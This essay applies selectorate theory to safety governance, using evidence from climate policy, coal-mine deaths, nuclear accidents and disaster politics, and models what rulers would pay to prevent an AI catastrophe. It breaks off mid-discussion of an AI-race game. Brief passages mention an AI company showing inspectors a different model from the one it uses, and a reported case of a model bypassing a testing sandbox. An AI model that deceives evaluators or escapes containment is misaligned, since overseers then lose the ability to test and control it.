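Comparisons between countries cannot easily separate the effects of democracy from those of other national differences. Bernauer and Böhmelt (2025), in *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?*, instead followed 160 countries from 1991 to 2022 to see how climate policy and emissions changed when a country became less democratic. They counted a fall of at least 0.1 on V-Dem's 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy as an episode of backsliding. They then used data from countries and years without backsliding to estimate what these outcomes would have been in each affected country without the decline.

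The study found that democratic backsliding had no significant effect on either the number of new climate policies or greenhouse gas emissions per person. The result was much the same when the study changed the definition of backsliding, counted only policies with a high expected impact, or looked only at right-wing governments. Backsliding usually means that election authorities and opposition parties become less independent, and both are components of the 2022 measure of coalition size, so the study comes close to testing what happens when a coalition shrinks.

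This test has a serious gap, as Bernauer and Böhmelt acknowledge. They counted the policies that governments adopted, not the ones they repealed, underfunded or stopped enforcing, so a ruler could abandon half of his predecessor's climate laws without changing the count. The effect should eventually show up in emissions, but power stations and cars last for decades, so it might take longer to appear than many of these episodes have lasted. The data also end before the recent reversal of federal climate policy in the United States. Bernauer and Böhmelt still hold that democracies, on average, have stricter climate policies than autocracies and have made more progress on emissions.

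### Promises and results in an AI treaty

No comparable data exist on AI agreements, so the rest of this paragraph is inference from the environmental record. If researchers scored governments' commitments on AI, their measure would probably resemble Bättig and Bernauer's, with points for signing declarations, publishing reports on time and paying for a joint secretariat. Large-coalition governments might well score higher. Those scores would be little evidence of whether their laboratories had delayed a dangerous model, since delay is the difficult step, as emission cuts were for climate.

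The two kinds of government could also break a promise in different ways. An elected government may leave a treaty openly after a change of leadership, as the United States has done. A ruler with a small coalition can stay in the treaty while his officials falsely report compliance, and a controlled press will not expose them. Other countries can at least see an open withdrawal and know that they need to respond.

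In the Chinese case, outsiders could measure pollution independently. Stoerk and Shen used satellite data to check claims that local officials had an interest in inflating, and the United States embassy in Beijing had been publishing hourly readings of fine particles since 2008, years before the city published its own. Both methods work because pollutants leave the factory and can be measured from outside. Satellites can also photograph a large data centre, but they cannot show whether the engineers inside have tested a model for dangerous capabilities. Checking that would require access to the laboratory, which a government that treats AI as a military asset has strong reasons to refuse.

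Officials' behaviour also depends on which target they are given. China's local officials enforced sulphur dioxide rules once their superiors counted the results, but some also attacked the monitors. A treaty that counted safety tests would probably lead to many tests, including easy ones. A limit on the computing power used to train a model would be easier to check than the quality of a test, but it would miss dangerous systems that need little computing.

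Most of China's measured progress on pollution came from national targets that no treaty required, for pollutants that harmed its own population. An AI agreement is therefore most likely to change behaviour in small-coalition states if it covers dangers their rulers already fear at home. For dangers they don't fear, other countries would have to offer something in return, as some environmental treaties do through funds that pay for compliance.

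## Industrial and nuclear safety in Soviet-type and democratic states

Industrial accidents may be a better guide than pollution to how governments would oversee AI laboratories. Smog builds up over years in public view, while an AI failure might be sudden and rare, like a reactor accident or a mine explosion.

A government can have a bad safety record because its leaders will not pay for protection, people below them hide the danger, or inspectors are too weak to enforce the rules. Selectorate theory's mechanism is the first of these. Small-coalition rulers also have a motive to restrict information, which is a coordination good, but a ruler who does not know that a reactor is faulty has not refused to pay for its repair.

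### Accident rates by country group

*Comparing Nuclear Accident Risks with Those from Other Energy Sources* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2010) uses a worldwide database of energy accidents kept by the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland to compare OECD members, mostly rich democracies, with all other countries. The comparison covers accidents between 1969 and 2000 that killed at least five people, at every stage from the mine or well to the power station. It measures deaths per gigawatt-year, roughly the electricity one large power station produces in a year.

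| Energy source | OECD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 0.085 | 0.111 |
| Oil | 0.132 | 0.897 |
| Coal | 0.157 | 0.597 without China; 6.169 in China (1994–99) |
| Hydropower | 0.003 | 10.285 |
| Nuclear, immediate deaths only | 0 | 0.048 |

Death rates were higher outside the OECD for every source, but the gap ranged from about 30 percent for natural gas to several thousandfold for hydropower. Most of the hydropower deaths came from one disaster, the collapse of the Banqiao and Shimantan dams in China in 1975, which killed about 26,000 people.

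The nuclear figure also depends on a single accident. Chernobyl killed 31 people immediately, but the agency cites estimates of 9,000 to 33,000 later deaths from radiation over 70 years. Counting them would raise the rate to between 14 and 51, higher than any other figure in the table. Before April 1986, neither the Soviet nor the OECD nuclear power industry had had a severe accident by this measure. A good record is therefore weak evidence that a government has a rare danger under control.

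The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of regime type, because OECD countries are richer as well as more democratic. Current OECD membership also doesn't always match a country's regime at the time of an accident. *Comparative Risk Assessment for Fossil Energy Chains Using Bayesian Model Averaging* (2020), a later study from the same institute, sorts countries by current membership, so it counts an accident in communist Poland as an OECD accident. According to the study, countries outside the OECD also probably report a smaller share of their accidents.

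Tselios and Tompkins, in *Can we prevent disasters using socioeconomic and political policy tools?*, studied 224 countries between 1960 and 2016 and found that socioeconomic factors mattered more than political ones. Poor countries had more disasters, though the effect of poverty was weaker for technological disasters than for natural ones. The method relies on changes within each country over time, so the influence of political institutions is hard to detect in the many countries where they barely changed.

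*Predictors of Societal Accident Proneness Across 92 Countries* (2016) found that countries with many road deaths also tend to have many workplace deaths and poor airline safety. Corruption and low education each predicted a worse record. Corruption is relevant to selectorate theory because a ruler can reward a supporter by exempting his factory from inspection, at no cost to the treasury. But in Clarke and Stone's corrected regressions, coalition size was a poor predictor of corruption. No published study appears to test coalition size directly against accident rates.

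### Coal deaths per tonne

Coal mining allows a longer comparison. The death rates for China and India in the 1990s come from a 2014 article in The Conversation by the China scholar Tim Wright, and the Chinese rate for 2014 comes from The Economist's *Mining safety* (2015). The other rates in the table are official deaths divided by official output.

| Country and period | Deaths per year | Deaths per million tonnes |
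|---|---|---|
| United States, 1907 | 3,242 | 7.4 |
| United States, 1970 | 260 | 0.47 |
| United States, 2013 | 20 | 0.02 |
| India, 1990s | about 130 | 0.5 |
| China, 1990s | about 6,000 | 5 |
| China, 2014 | 931 | 0.24 |
| China, 2020 | 225 | 0.06 |

The Soviet Union published almost no figures on workplace deaths between the 1930s and the late 1980s, so there is no reliable Soviet series to compare with these.

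In 1907 American miners died at a higher rate per tonne than Chinese miners did in the 1990s. The United States had competitive elections, although most women and many Black citizens could not vote. Those elections did not make the mines safe at an income per person that economic historians estimate was roughly comparable to China's in the early 2000s.

Congress also acted late, passing a strict mine safety law in 1969, the year after an explosion killed 78 men at Farmington, West Virginia. Mining deaths per hour worked fell by about 70 percent between 1970 and 1980, according to MSHA, the federal mine safety agency.

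India is a fairer comparison for China in the 1990s, because both countries were poor. India's death rate per tonne of coal was a tenth of China's, and selectorate theory would predict a lower rate in a country with a larger coalition. But most Indian coal came from open pits, which are much safer than the underground mines that produced nearly all of China's, and India has only recently begun to record its mine accidents fully. These differences could account for much of the gap.

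Deaths per tonne of coal also make less mechanized countries look worse. The Economist counted 5.8 million coal miners in China and 80,000 in the United States. China's 931 deaths in 2014 come to 16 per 100,000 miners, while the 20 American deaths in 2013 come to 25. American mines had about one-tenth as many deaths per tonne, mainly because each American miner dug far more coal.

### Fixing the mines in China

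Chinese leaders decided in the early 2000s to reduce mine deaths. According to The Economist's figures, deaths per million tonnes fell twentyfold between 2002 and 2014, while output more than doubled. The United States took from 1907 to 1970 to achieve a sixteenfold fall, but China could buy equipment and copy methods that other countries had already developed.

Some of China's official figures for coal mining deaths are doubtful. A 2004 U.S. Congress record cited an expert at a Chinese mining university who estimated 12 deaths per million tonnes, about three times the official rate. *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups* (2022) concludes that mines deliberately compromise safety measures and questions the official success story.

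However, faking the whole improvement would have meant concealing thousands of deaths every year. Wright's *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* (2021) considers that almost impossible. *China trumpets new coal mine safety achievements in 2020* (2021), by the Hong Kong labour rights group China Labour Bulletin, reports that the official figures for 2020 roughly match the group's own count of accidents. An independent count would miss successful cover-ups, but mines seem unlikely to have hidden most of their deaths for two decades.

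Wright attributes the improvement partly to economic development and a changing labour market, and argues that state commitment was central to its speed and size. So a small-coalition state can fix a safety problem that mostly kills people with no political influence.

The state closed small private mines and moved production to large, mostly state-owned ones, which may have made the safety reforms easier for the leadership to accept. Hou Ruining reported on the Chinese news site Jiemian in 2023 that 90 percent of small independent pits had closed or changed status. State mining companies, which are much closer to the leadership than private pit owners, gained market share. Explaining the reforms by this benefit to state companies is an interpretation, but it fits selectorate theory better than explaining them by concern for miners. By the same reasoning, a small-coalition government might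 find it easy to shut down small AI developers for safety reasons and hard to restrain the large firms it depends on.

Local officials were the main obstacle to mine safety in China. Li and Taylor, in *Regulating Death in China's Free Market*, describe incentives that led officials to neglect miners' safety despite many central directives. In 2005, after Beijing ordered officials to give up their shares in coal mines, thousands admitted owning some. Shi and Xi, in *Race to Safety*, found that mine deaths in one city rose and fell with deaths in other cities of the same province, but not with those across the provincial border. Officials in a province compete for the same promotions, so one explanation is that they try only as hard on safety as their rivals do.

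On 22 May 2026 a gas explosion at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi province killed 82 people, the worst Chinese mining accident since 2009. Origo's *Rejtett alagutak, álcázott átjárók* (2026), in Hungarian, summarizes reports by Reuters and Chinese state media that the operators kept two sets of plans, one real and one for inspectors. They hid illegal tunnels behind false doors made of wire mesh and plastic bags sprayed with mortar. When inspectors came, someone outside warned the workers, who closed the doors and smeared them with coal dust. Official records showed 124 people underground, but there were 247. The missing workers had no tracking devices, which slowed the rescue.

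Inspectors had found hidden working areas in 2025 and fined the company, which carried on. The authorities have since placed county safety officials under investigation (Global Times, *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation*, 2026), along with a deputy head of the provincial emergency department (Liang, *Chinese safety official investigated over deadly Liushenyu Coal Mine blast*, 2026).

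China's leaders had paid for mine inspections and wanted them to work, so Liushenyu was mainly a failure of information and enforcement. An AI company could deceive inspectors more easily than a mine could, because it would not have to hide tunnels. It could, for instance, give inspectors one model to test while using another.

### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 had all three causes. The fullest official account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised their 1986 report.

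The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that uses graphite to sustain the chain reaction and boiling water to carry away the heat. Once some of the fuel has burned, steam bubbles in the water can speed up the reaction, which produces more heat and more steam. A new RBMK contained extra neutron absorbers that limited this effect. The designers allowed operators to remove them as the fuel burned, which got more energy out of each load of fuel but made the reactor less stable.

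The control rods, which operators lower into the core to stop the reaction, had a different fault. Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing part. When a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly sped up the reaction there. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully. The enclosure around the core could withstand the steam from only two burst fuel channels, out of more than 1,600.

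Soviet engineers had several warnings. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 and a fuel failure at Chernobyl in 1982 exposed weaknesses in the design. In 1983 staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the effect of the graphite. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes. A letter of February 1984, in a volunteer translation on the site Forgotten Chernobyl, shows his institute discussing the problem. But he did not change the rods, and the plants never adopted the restrictions he recommended. According to the IAEA's advisers, many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. Chernobyl's staff did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident.

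Demand for electricity contributed to the accident on the day. The plant planned to test its backup power while shutting the reactor down for maintenance. Dyatlov (1991), in *How it was*, recalls that the grid dispatcher forbade the staff to reduce power further because another power station was late in starting up. Dyatlov was in charge that night and later went to prison for the accident, so he had reason to stress outside causes, but the IAEA's advisers agree that the reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours. The delay changed conditions in the core. The staff could not hold the power at the planned 700 megawatts, so they ran the test at 200 with nearly all the control rods raised. When they then shut the reactor down, the falling rods probably helped to cause the final surge.

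The government evacuated the nearby city of Pripyat about 36 hours later, but told the wider public nothing until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. The chemist Valery Legasov presented the Soviet account to foreign experts in Vienna that August. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), he said the designers' only fault was failing to foresee the "awkward and silly acts of the operators". The Soviet delegation did not mention the fault in the rods.

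Foreign experts accepted this explanation but later had to retract much of it. Some of the supposed violations, including running the reactor below 700 megawatts, had broken no rule. The IAEA's advisers still thought the operators had made poor decisions, especially in changing the test on the spot. Dyatlov rejected even that criticism in a point-by-point reply published in Nuclear Engineering International.

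The Chernobyl accident happened partly because Soviet authorities were unwilling to pay for safer reactors. The regulator had approved the RBMK design even though the design failed to meet many Soviet safety requirements, and it was too weak to resist pressure for production. After the accident, Soviet engineers installed up to 90 extra absorbers in each reactor, switched to more enriched fuel and made the shutdown system faster. They had known before 1986 that some of these changes were necessary. Ten years after the accident, eleven RBMK reactors in Russia and two in Lithuania were still running (IAEA, 1996), so engineers had been able to make the design safer without abandoning it.

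It is less clear whether the Soviet leaders themselves refused to pay for prevention. According to minutes that became public after the Soviet collapse, Mikhail Gorbachev complained to nuclear officials at a Politburo meeting in July 1986 that they had assured the leadership for thirty years that reactors were safe. He may have said this to avoid blame. But he may also not have known about the fault in the rods before the accident. The chief designer had warned every plant with an RBMK, but the recipients largely ignored the warning, and it may never have reached the Politburo. After the accident, the leadership approved enormous spending on the clean-up, which involved about 600,000 workers.

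### Secrecy and weak regulators in democracies

Two accidents in 1957 allow a closer comparison of Soviet and democratic secrecy because both happened at plants that made plutonium for nuclear weapons. On 29 September, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plant near Kyshtym in the Urals after its cooling system failed and nobody repaired it. The authorities eventually moved about 10,000 people away. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989, although the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev had described it in a British magazine in 1976. The CIA had known about the accident for years and had not disclosed it either.

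Eleven days later a fire broke out in a reactor at Windscale in north-west England. The British government banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres around the plant, so it could not hide the accident, but it did hide the causes. The physicist William Penney led an inquiry that finished within weeks, but Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld its report because he feared it would endanger nuclear cooperation with the United States. He published a shorter version that put more of the blame on the staff. The full report came out in January 1988.

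Later accidents at democracies' civilian power stations led to much faster disclosure:

| Accident | Purpose of the plant | Time until a full official account of the causes |
|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | Plutonium for weapons | 32 years |
| Windscale, 1957 | Plutonium for weapons | 30 years |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Electricity | 7 months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Electricity | About 5 years |
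| Fukushima, 2011 | Electricity | 16 months |

Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but the military purpose of the two plants that had accidents in 1957 seems to have mattered more than the size of the coalition. If so, elections would do little to stop governments from concealing accidents in military AI programmes.

Democracies also ignored warnings. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Little radiation escaped. The presidential commission on the accident found that operators at an Ohio plant had made the same mistake with the same kind of valve in 1977. Engineers at the company that built both reactors had urged it to send customers clearer instructions, but it had not. The response to the discovery at Ignalina was similar, except that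 the commission published its findings within months.

The tsunami that struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 was more than twice as high as the plant could withstand. In 2008 the owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had calculated that a wave of 15.7 metres was possible. It commissioned more studies instead of building defences, and did not give the regulator the figure until four days before the disaster. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the company. In 2016 the company admitted that its president had told staff not to use the word "meltdown".

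Fukushima is therefore a case of both unwillingness to pay and a weak regulator in a country with a large coalition. Voters didn't clearly punish the neglect either. Prime Minister Naoto Kan, whose party had been in power for eighteen months when the tsunami struck, resigned that summer. In 2012 voters returned the Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed Japan for most of the half-century in which the plant was built and regulated. Other issues also influenced the election, but a leader who expects voters to blame whoever is in office when a disaster happens has little to gain from preventing one that will probably happen after they leave.

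The stronger pressure for safety came from public anger, which threatened the whole industry. After Three Mile Island, American power companies set up their own institute to inspect one another's plants, because another accident anywhere could have closed them all. Japan shut down every reactor after Fukushima and created a new regulator before it let any restart under new rules. AI companies in a democracy might police one another for the same reason. A small-coalition government that wants AI for its army or police can protect its companies from public anger, so they would have less reason to police one another.

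## Disaster protection when the ruling group is exposed

Mine explosions and reactor accidents rarely hurt the people who keep a ruler in power, but an earthquake or cyclone that strikes the capital can. Natural disasters are therefore the closest available test of whether small-coalition rulers pay for protection that covers their own circle along with everybody else. Governments can reduce deaths from these disasters by enforcing building codes, training rescue workers and running warning systems.

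### Which disasters cost leaders their jobs

In *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, Quiroz Flores and Smith (2012) used selectorate theory, which Smith helped to found, to study how disasters affect protests and leaders' time in office. A leader who needs millions of supporters can keep them safe only by protecting nearly everyone, so a high death toll makes her look incompetent. Deaths among the public do little to endanger a leader who needs only a few dozen supporters, because he can compensate any of them who lose a house. The theory therefore predicts that more people will die in disasters under leaders with small coalitions.

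A disaster can still threaten a small-coalition ruler, because it may weaken the police and drive unhappy people into camps where they can organise. When Cyclone Nargis struck Burma in 2008, the military government did not evacuate the coast, and within a week the army began forcing survivors out of makeshift camps, schools and monasteries. Quiroz Flores and Smith also contrast China's large relief effort after the 2008 earthquake in Sichuan, a politically important province, with what they call half-hearted help after the 2010 earthquake in remote Qinghai. That judgement seems harsh, since China's president and premier both visited the Qinghai area within days.

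Their disaster data come from EM-DAT, an international database that lists an event if it kills at least ten people, affects at least 100, or leads to a state of emergency or a call for outside help. They compared each country's yearly disasters and deaths with the number of anti-government demonstrations and with the dates on which 1,111 leaders left office between 1961 and 2004. They measured coalition size with the five-step score from the 2003 book.

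In the countries with the smallest coalitions, each additional disaster was associated with about 2 percent more protest, while the number of deaths made no clear difference. In the countries with the largest coalitions, the number of disasters did not increase protest, but a higher death toll did in four of the six versions of the analysis.

The results for leaders' survival followed the same pattern. Quiroz Flores and Smith also repeated the analysis using the Polity democracy score instead of coalition size and describe the results as similar. The table shows how much a leader's risk of losing office changes in each version, calculated from their coefficients.

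| Event | Smallest coalition | Largest coalition | Lowest democracy score | Highest democracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five disasters in a year, no deaths | +21% | −7% | +11% | −3% |
| A further 10,000 deaths | +8% | +94% | +37% | +29% |

Disasters endanger autocrats and do democratic leaders no harm whether the analysis uses the coalition score or the democracy score, but the effect of deaths depends on which score is used. With the coalition score, 10,000 deaths nearly double the risk for a large-coalition leader and barely affect a small-coalition one. With the democracy score, deaths are about equally dangerous to both kinds of leader. Even with the coalition score, the difference between small and large coalitions in the effect of deaths is only about 1.3 times its standard error, which is not statistically significant.

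Secrecy could also hide a political effect of deaths in autocracies. China, for example, treated the death tolls of natural disasters as state secrets until 2005. If a government conceals how many people died, its citizens can't protest about the number and researchers can't record it. Concealed death tolls may partly explain the finding that small-coalition rulers escape blame for deaths.

### Whether small coalitions have more deaths

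On average, fewer people die in disasters in countries with the largest coalitions, but many of those countries are also rich. To separate the two effects, Quiroz Flores and Smith ran a regression on 5,157 country-years that included income, population and the number of disasters. Greater wealth was associated with fewer deaths in large-coalition countries but not in small-coalition ones. This is consistent with the idea that small-coalition rulers don't spend extra money on protecting the public.

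The advantage of a large coalition in this regression is smaller than it first appears. For a country with the sample's average income (about $1,600 per person), population (8.4 million) and number of disasters (2.4 a year), the coefficients imply almost the same death toll at the lowest and highest coalition scores. For a country with an income of $11,000 per person and 10 million people, they imply about a quarter fewer deaths at the highest score than at the lowest. The advantage shrinks as population grows and disappears at around 30 million people, though the estimates are too imprecise to give an exact figure.

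When they compared each country only with itself over time, coalition size had no clear effect on deaths. They attribute this to how rarely institutions change. A method designed for such slow-changing factors gave results similar to those of the first regression. The evidence that small coalitions lead to more deaths is therefore suggestive but fairly weak, and it is weakest for poor countries and for the large countries that matter most for AI.

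### Floods and elections

EM-DAT can also leave out successful protection, since a flood that kills nobody because the government prepared well may never enter the database. To avoid this, *Climate Impacts, Political Institutions, and Leader Survival*, by Smirnov, Steinwand and colleagues, uses weather records instead of reported disasters. It matches monthly rainfall and a drought index to 1,495 leaders between 1950 and 2010, and distinguishes regular exits, which follow a country's own rules, from irregular ones such as coups.

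A full autocrat had a 9.6 percent chance of a regular exit within four years when rainfall was very low and a 20.4 percent chance when it was very high. For a full democrat, the chances were 62.4 and 60.6 percent, respectively. These percentages probably exaggerate the effect of floods, because countries with very little rain include desert monarchies whose rulers seldom leave office. But the pattern remained when Smirnov and colleagues measured rainfall against each country's own average. A full autocrat's rate of regular exit was about a third higher when the wettest month was 100 millimetres above normal.

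Smirnov and colleagues suggest that a ruling group may replace its leader after a flood to calm the public while keeping power for itself. If so, a disaster is more dangerous to the leader than to his supporters, who may not see much reason to pay for prevention. The researchers found no significant effect of floods on coups and other irregular exits, but the 251 such exits were too few to rule one out. Drought had no significant effect on regular or irregular exits, which they attribute to its slow development.

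Ahlerup (2013), in *Natural Disasters and Government Turnover*, studied 212 competitive executive elections in 58 countries between 1976 and 2007. The governing party's ideology changed in 34 percent of them. Each additional disaster raised the probability of a change by about 3 percentage points, and each geophysical disaster, such as an earthquake or volcanic eruption, raised it by about 20 points. To check that the earthquakes caused the turnover, he used seismic records of strong earthquakes, which a government can't influence, and the estimate rose to about 32 points. Earthquakes in the year before or after the election had no effect. Only 33 of the elections took place in a year with a geophysical disaster, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

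Ahlerup found that the effect of disasters nearly disappeared in strongly democratic countries. This agrees with Quiroz Flores and Smith's finding that disasters are more dangerous to leaders in less democratic countries, though Ahlerup's result appears only when he divides countries at a cutoff, not when he uses the full democracy scale. The mechanism also seems different. The effect disappeared when he added years without an election, so these governments lost power in elections, not through protests in camps. Because every country in his sample held competitive elections, the study does not cover rulers who depend on a few dozen people.

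Ahlerup also asks why disasters should help democratic leaders instead of leaving them unaffected. Quiroz Flores and Smith answer that relief work lets leaders hand out benefits and show competence. This may also mean that voters reward relief more than preparation. The studies disagree about which disasters matter. Ahlerup found no effect of floods but a clear effect of the category that includes droughts, wildfires and extreme temperatures, which is almost the reverse of what Smirnov and colleagues found.

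### Sea-level stations and coastal capitals

A ruler's risk of losing office shows which disasters he has reason to prevent, but not whether he pays for protection. *Protecting People from Natural Disasters* (Quiroz Flores 2015) measures protection more directly by counting sea-level stations in different countries, which record the height of the water and supply data for tsunami and storm-surge warnings. The number of stations is a better measure of a government's effort than a death toll, which also depends on where the wave strikes, how many people live there and how honestly officials report the dead.

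He treats the number of stations as a lower bound on protection. A station can detect a wave, but moving people out of its path also takes sirens, roads and officials willing to order an evacuation. Burma lacked the evacuation when Cyclone Nargis struck in 2008, although India's weather service said it had warned the Burmese government two days before the cyclone reached land. About 138,000 people died or went missing.

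Quiroz Flores found that leaders with large coalitions installed more stations than leaders with small ones, as the theory predicts. He also argued that autocrats will provide large-scale protection if their own coalition is in danger. He tested this using the location of the capital, where the ruler's essential supporters usually live. Countries with a capital near the coast had more stations, whatever their political system.

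This is the best evidence so far for the survival prediction, because it concerns something governments built. Sea-level stations are also hard to turn into a club good. A government could keep the readings secret, but a warning broad enough to empty the capital's waterfront reaches everyone who lives there, so it protects fishermen whose support the ruler doesn't need as well as his supporters.

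Other causes could produce the same pattern. Ships and harbour engineers also use sea-level stations, and many coastal capitals are major ports. A coastal capital may also contain much of the country's population and tax base, which a ruler would protect for the revenue. Foreign governments and international programmes have helped install stations and may have chosen places with good transport and trained staff. A ruler might also fear angry crowds in the capital more than the loss of his friends' houses. Quiroz Flores and Smith expect protests to be most likely after disasters in capitals and other large cities.

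If the capital's location matters because leaders want to keep their coalition safe, it should matter most under small coalitions, since a leader with a large coalition already has reasons to protect every inhabited coast. But the effect appears across political systems, which fits the explanation based on ports at least as well.

Countries that have moved their capitals could provide a better test. Brazil moved its capital from Rio de Janeiro to Brasília in 1960, Nigeria from Lagos to Abuja in 1991, and Burma's generals left Yangon for Naypyidaw, about 300 km to the north, in 2005. Each time, the ruling group went inland while the port and most of the coastal population stayed. If governments then installed fewer stations or neglected the old ones, the coalition's reduced exposure would be the likely reason.

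Observers have mostly suggested that the generals had military and strategic motives for moving Burma's capital from Yangon, and storms were probably not the reason. But when Cyclone Nargis flooded the Irrawaddy delta and damaged Yangon, the government was well out of the storm's reach.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

None of these studies looked at AI, so applying their findings to it is inference. Shared exposure is the feature that applies best. A pathogen designed with an AI model's help could spread in the capital as easily as in a distant province, and an AI system that escaped control might disable networks that the ruler's own security forces use. If coastal capitals do lead small-coalition rulers to install warning stations, the same rulers should pay for some protection against these dangers. They could have much more reason to prevent an AI disaster than a flood, because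 the worst AI disasters could end the regime.

Exposure to catastrophic AI risk is harder to judge than exposure to the sea. Anyone can see from a map whether the capital is near the coast, but a ruler may not know whether a separate military network or a vaccine stockpile would protect him. If he wrongly believes they would, he may behave like a government with an inland capital.

An autocrat has more reason to prevent an AI disaster than to prepare for a natural one. He cannot stop an earthquake, only reduce the number of deaths, which may not affect his hold on power. People cause AI disasters, so a government can try to prevent the event itself, which the studies link to the removal of autocrats. But the effect of an ordinary disaster is small. Quiroz Flores and Smith estimate that one more disaster raises a small-coalition ruler's risk of losing office by about 4 percent of its existing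 level. That would not justify delaying a valuable AI system, so his incentive depends mostly on his fear of something far worse than an ordinary disaster.

Natural disasters are also frequent. The average country in the sample had more than two a year, so governments have experience of what goes wrong and can estimate the danger from past events. No government has experienced an AI catastrophe, so a ruler who doubts that one is possible has no past cases to change his mind.

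AI risk may also create less political pressure than floods do. Drought, which develops slowly, had no significant effect on leaders' survival in Smirnov and colleagues' data. Dangerous AI capabilities could build up just as slowly inside a laboratory, where the public can't see them.

Governments already know what to do about coastal flooding. A sea-level station is cheap, engineers agree on what its readings mean, and installing one does not require the ruler to give up anything else he wants. By contrast, researchers still disagree about how to test whether an AI system is dangerous, and a bad result might mean delaying a system that the army or a favoured company is waiting for. The evidence from coastal capitals therefore gives more reason to expect small-coalition rulers to fund AI monitoring and warning systems than to expect them to stop building AI.

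## AI catastrophe as a threat to the ruler's own survival

If rulers install sea-level stations because their capitals are near the coast, they may also pay to prevent an AI catastrophe that would remove them from power. The selectorate model can be used to estimate roughly how much they would pay. The published model does not include disasters, so the extension here is new. Its figures come from recalculating Zeilberger's example.

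### What survival is worth to a ruler

Suppose a regime-ending catastrophe could happen before the next round, and a safeguard would lower its probability by Δq. A ruler who avoids the catastrophe keeps her surplus M in every later round. Those rounds together are worth δ/(1−δ) times M to her now, so she gains by paying for the safeguard if

Δq · [δ/(1−δ)] · M > cost of the safeguard

The money must come out of her surplus, because she already gives her supporters just enough to keep them from defecting. In Zeilberger's example δ is 0.5, so all future rounds together are worth one round's surplus. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is then worth 1 percent of M. The table also shows how that value changes if the ruler and her supporters are more patient, or if holding office is worth 100,000 a round to her apart from the money.

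| Coalition size | Surplus per round (δ = 0.5) | Value of one percentage point less risk (δ = 0.5) | Same, with δ = 0.9 | Same, with δ = 0.5 and office worth 100,000 a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28,000 | 280 | 3,450 | 1,280 |
| 300 | 20,800 | 208 | 3,400 | 1,208 |
| 3,000 | 4,100 | 41 | 2,670 | 1,041 |

With δ at 0.5 and no separate value of office, the ruler with 30 supporters would pay nearly seven times as much as the ruler with 3,000, even if she cared nothing for the population. This is the strongest form of the survival prediction. The sums are still small, since the ruler with 300 supporters would pay 208, about 0.2 percent of revenue. That is less than the expected revenue loss of 521 from an equally likely accident that halved one round's income, because most of that revenue goes to public goods and supporters rather than to her.

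The sevenfold gap depends on impatience. When δ is 0.9, supporters in a coalition of 3,000 also worry about losing their future rewards, so their leader can keep far more, and the gap shrinks to about 30 percent. It also shrinks if both rulers value office highly for its own sake. A president and a dictator would both lose their lives in a catastrophe that killed the whole government.

The model also simplifies in the opposite direction by assuming that incumbents never lose office in ordinary politics, when real elected leaders often do. If the ruler with 3,000 supporters had a one in four chance of losing office that way each round, the safeguard would be worth about 25 to her instead of 41. But her many supporters would want the protection for themselves, which would give her another reason to pay for it.

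The ruler's inner circle should also be more willing to pay for preventing an AI catastrophe than for flood defences. After a flood, its members can replace the leader and keep their privileges, which they could not do after a catastrophe that ended the regime.

### Why a ruler might still not pay

A ruler has less incentive to prevent an AI catastrophe if she can protect herself separately. Suppose the ruler with 300 supporters can cut the risk by one percentage point at a cost of 150. Prevention is worth 208 to her, so she gains 58. But for 50 she could buy a separate military network and a vaccine stockpile for her circle, which would keep her in power in four out of five such disasters. This protection is worth 166 to her, so she gains 116. Once she has it, prevention is worth only 42 to her, so she will not pay 150 for it, and the rest of the population stays exposed to the original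 danger.

The ruler also has to believe in the danger. If she thinks the safeguard would lower the risk by 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, its value to her falls from 208 to 2. Her belief depends partly on what subordinates tell her, and they may not report a danger. Soviet leaders, for example, may never have heard about the fault in the control rods at Chernobyl. Foreign tests can provide some of the missing information. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a testing sandbox (a closed environment meant to limit what a system can reach) at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. Because the test took place in Britain, local officials in China could not have hidden the result from Beijing.

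The ruler may also expect to gain from the dangerous system. If it would raise her surplus by a fifth in every later round, she gains on average as long as the chance that it ends her rule is below one in six. That limit is the same with 30 supporters or 3,000, because both the gain and the loss are proportional to her surplus. Having more to lose therefore does not make her more cautious if her gain from AI grows in proportion.

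AI could also protect a ruler from human rivals. Knutsen and colleagues found a 10 percent yearly risk of breakdown in regimes with one supporting group. If AI policing halved that risk, a ruler who wanted to stay in power would have reason to build the system as long as the yearly chance that the AI itself would end her rule was below about 5 percent.

### When rival states keep racing

A ruler still has reason to prevent accidents at home when other countries are careless. If two countries each have a 1 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, a safeguard that eliminates the risk from one of them lowers the total risk by about one percentage point. Pausing development is different because the other country may then build the same system first.

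Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to ask when self-interest would lead a state to pause development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all economically relevant tasks. Two states each choose to race or to pause. If a state races and builds superintelligence first, there is a 15 percent chance that its system escapes control, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. If a state pauses and still builds it first, its system is safe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is a loss of C for both states.

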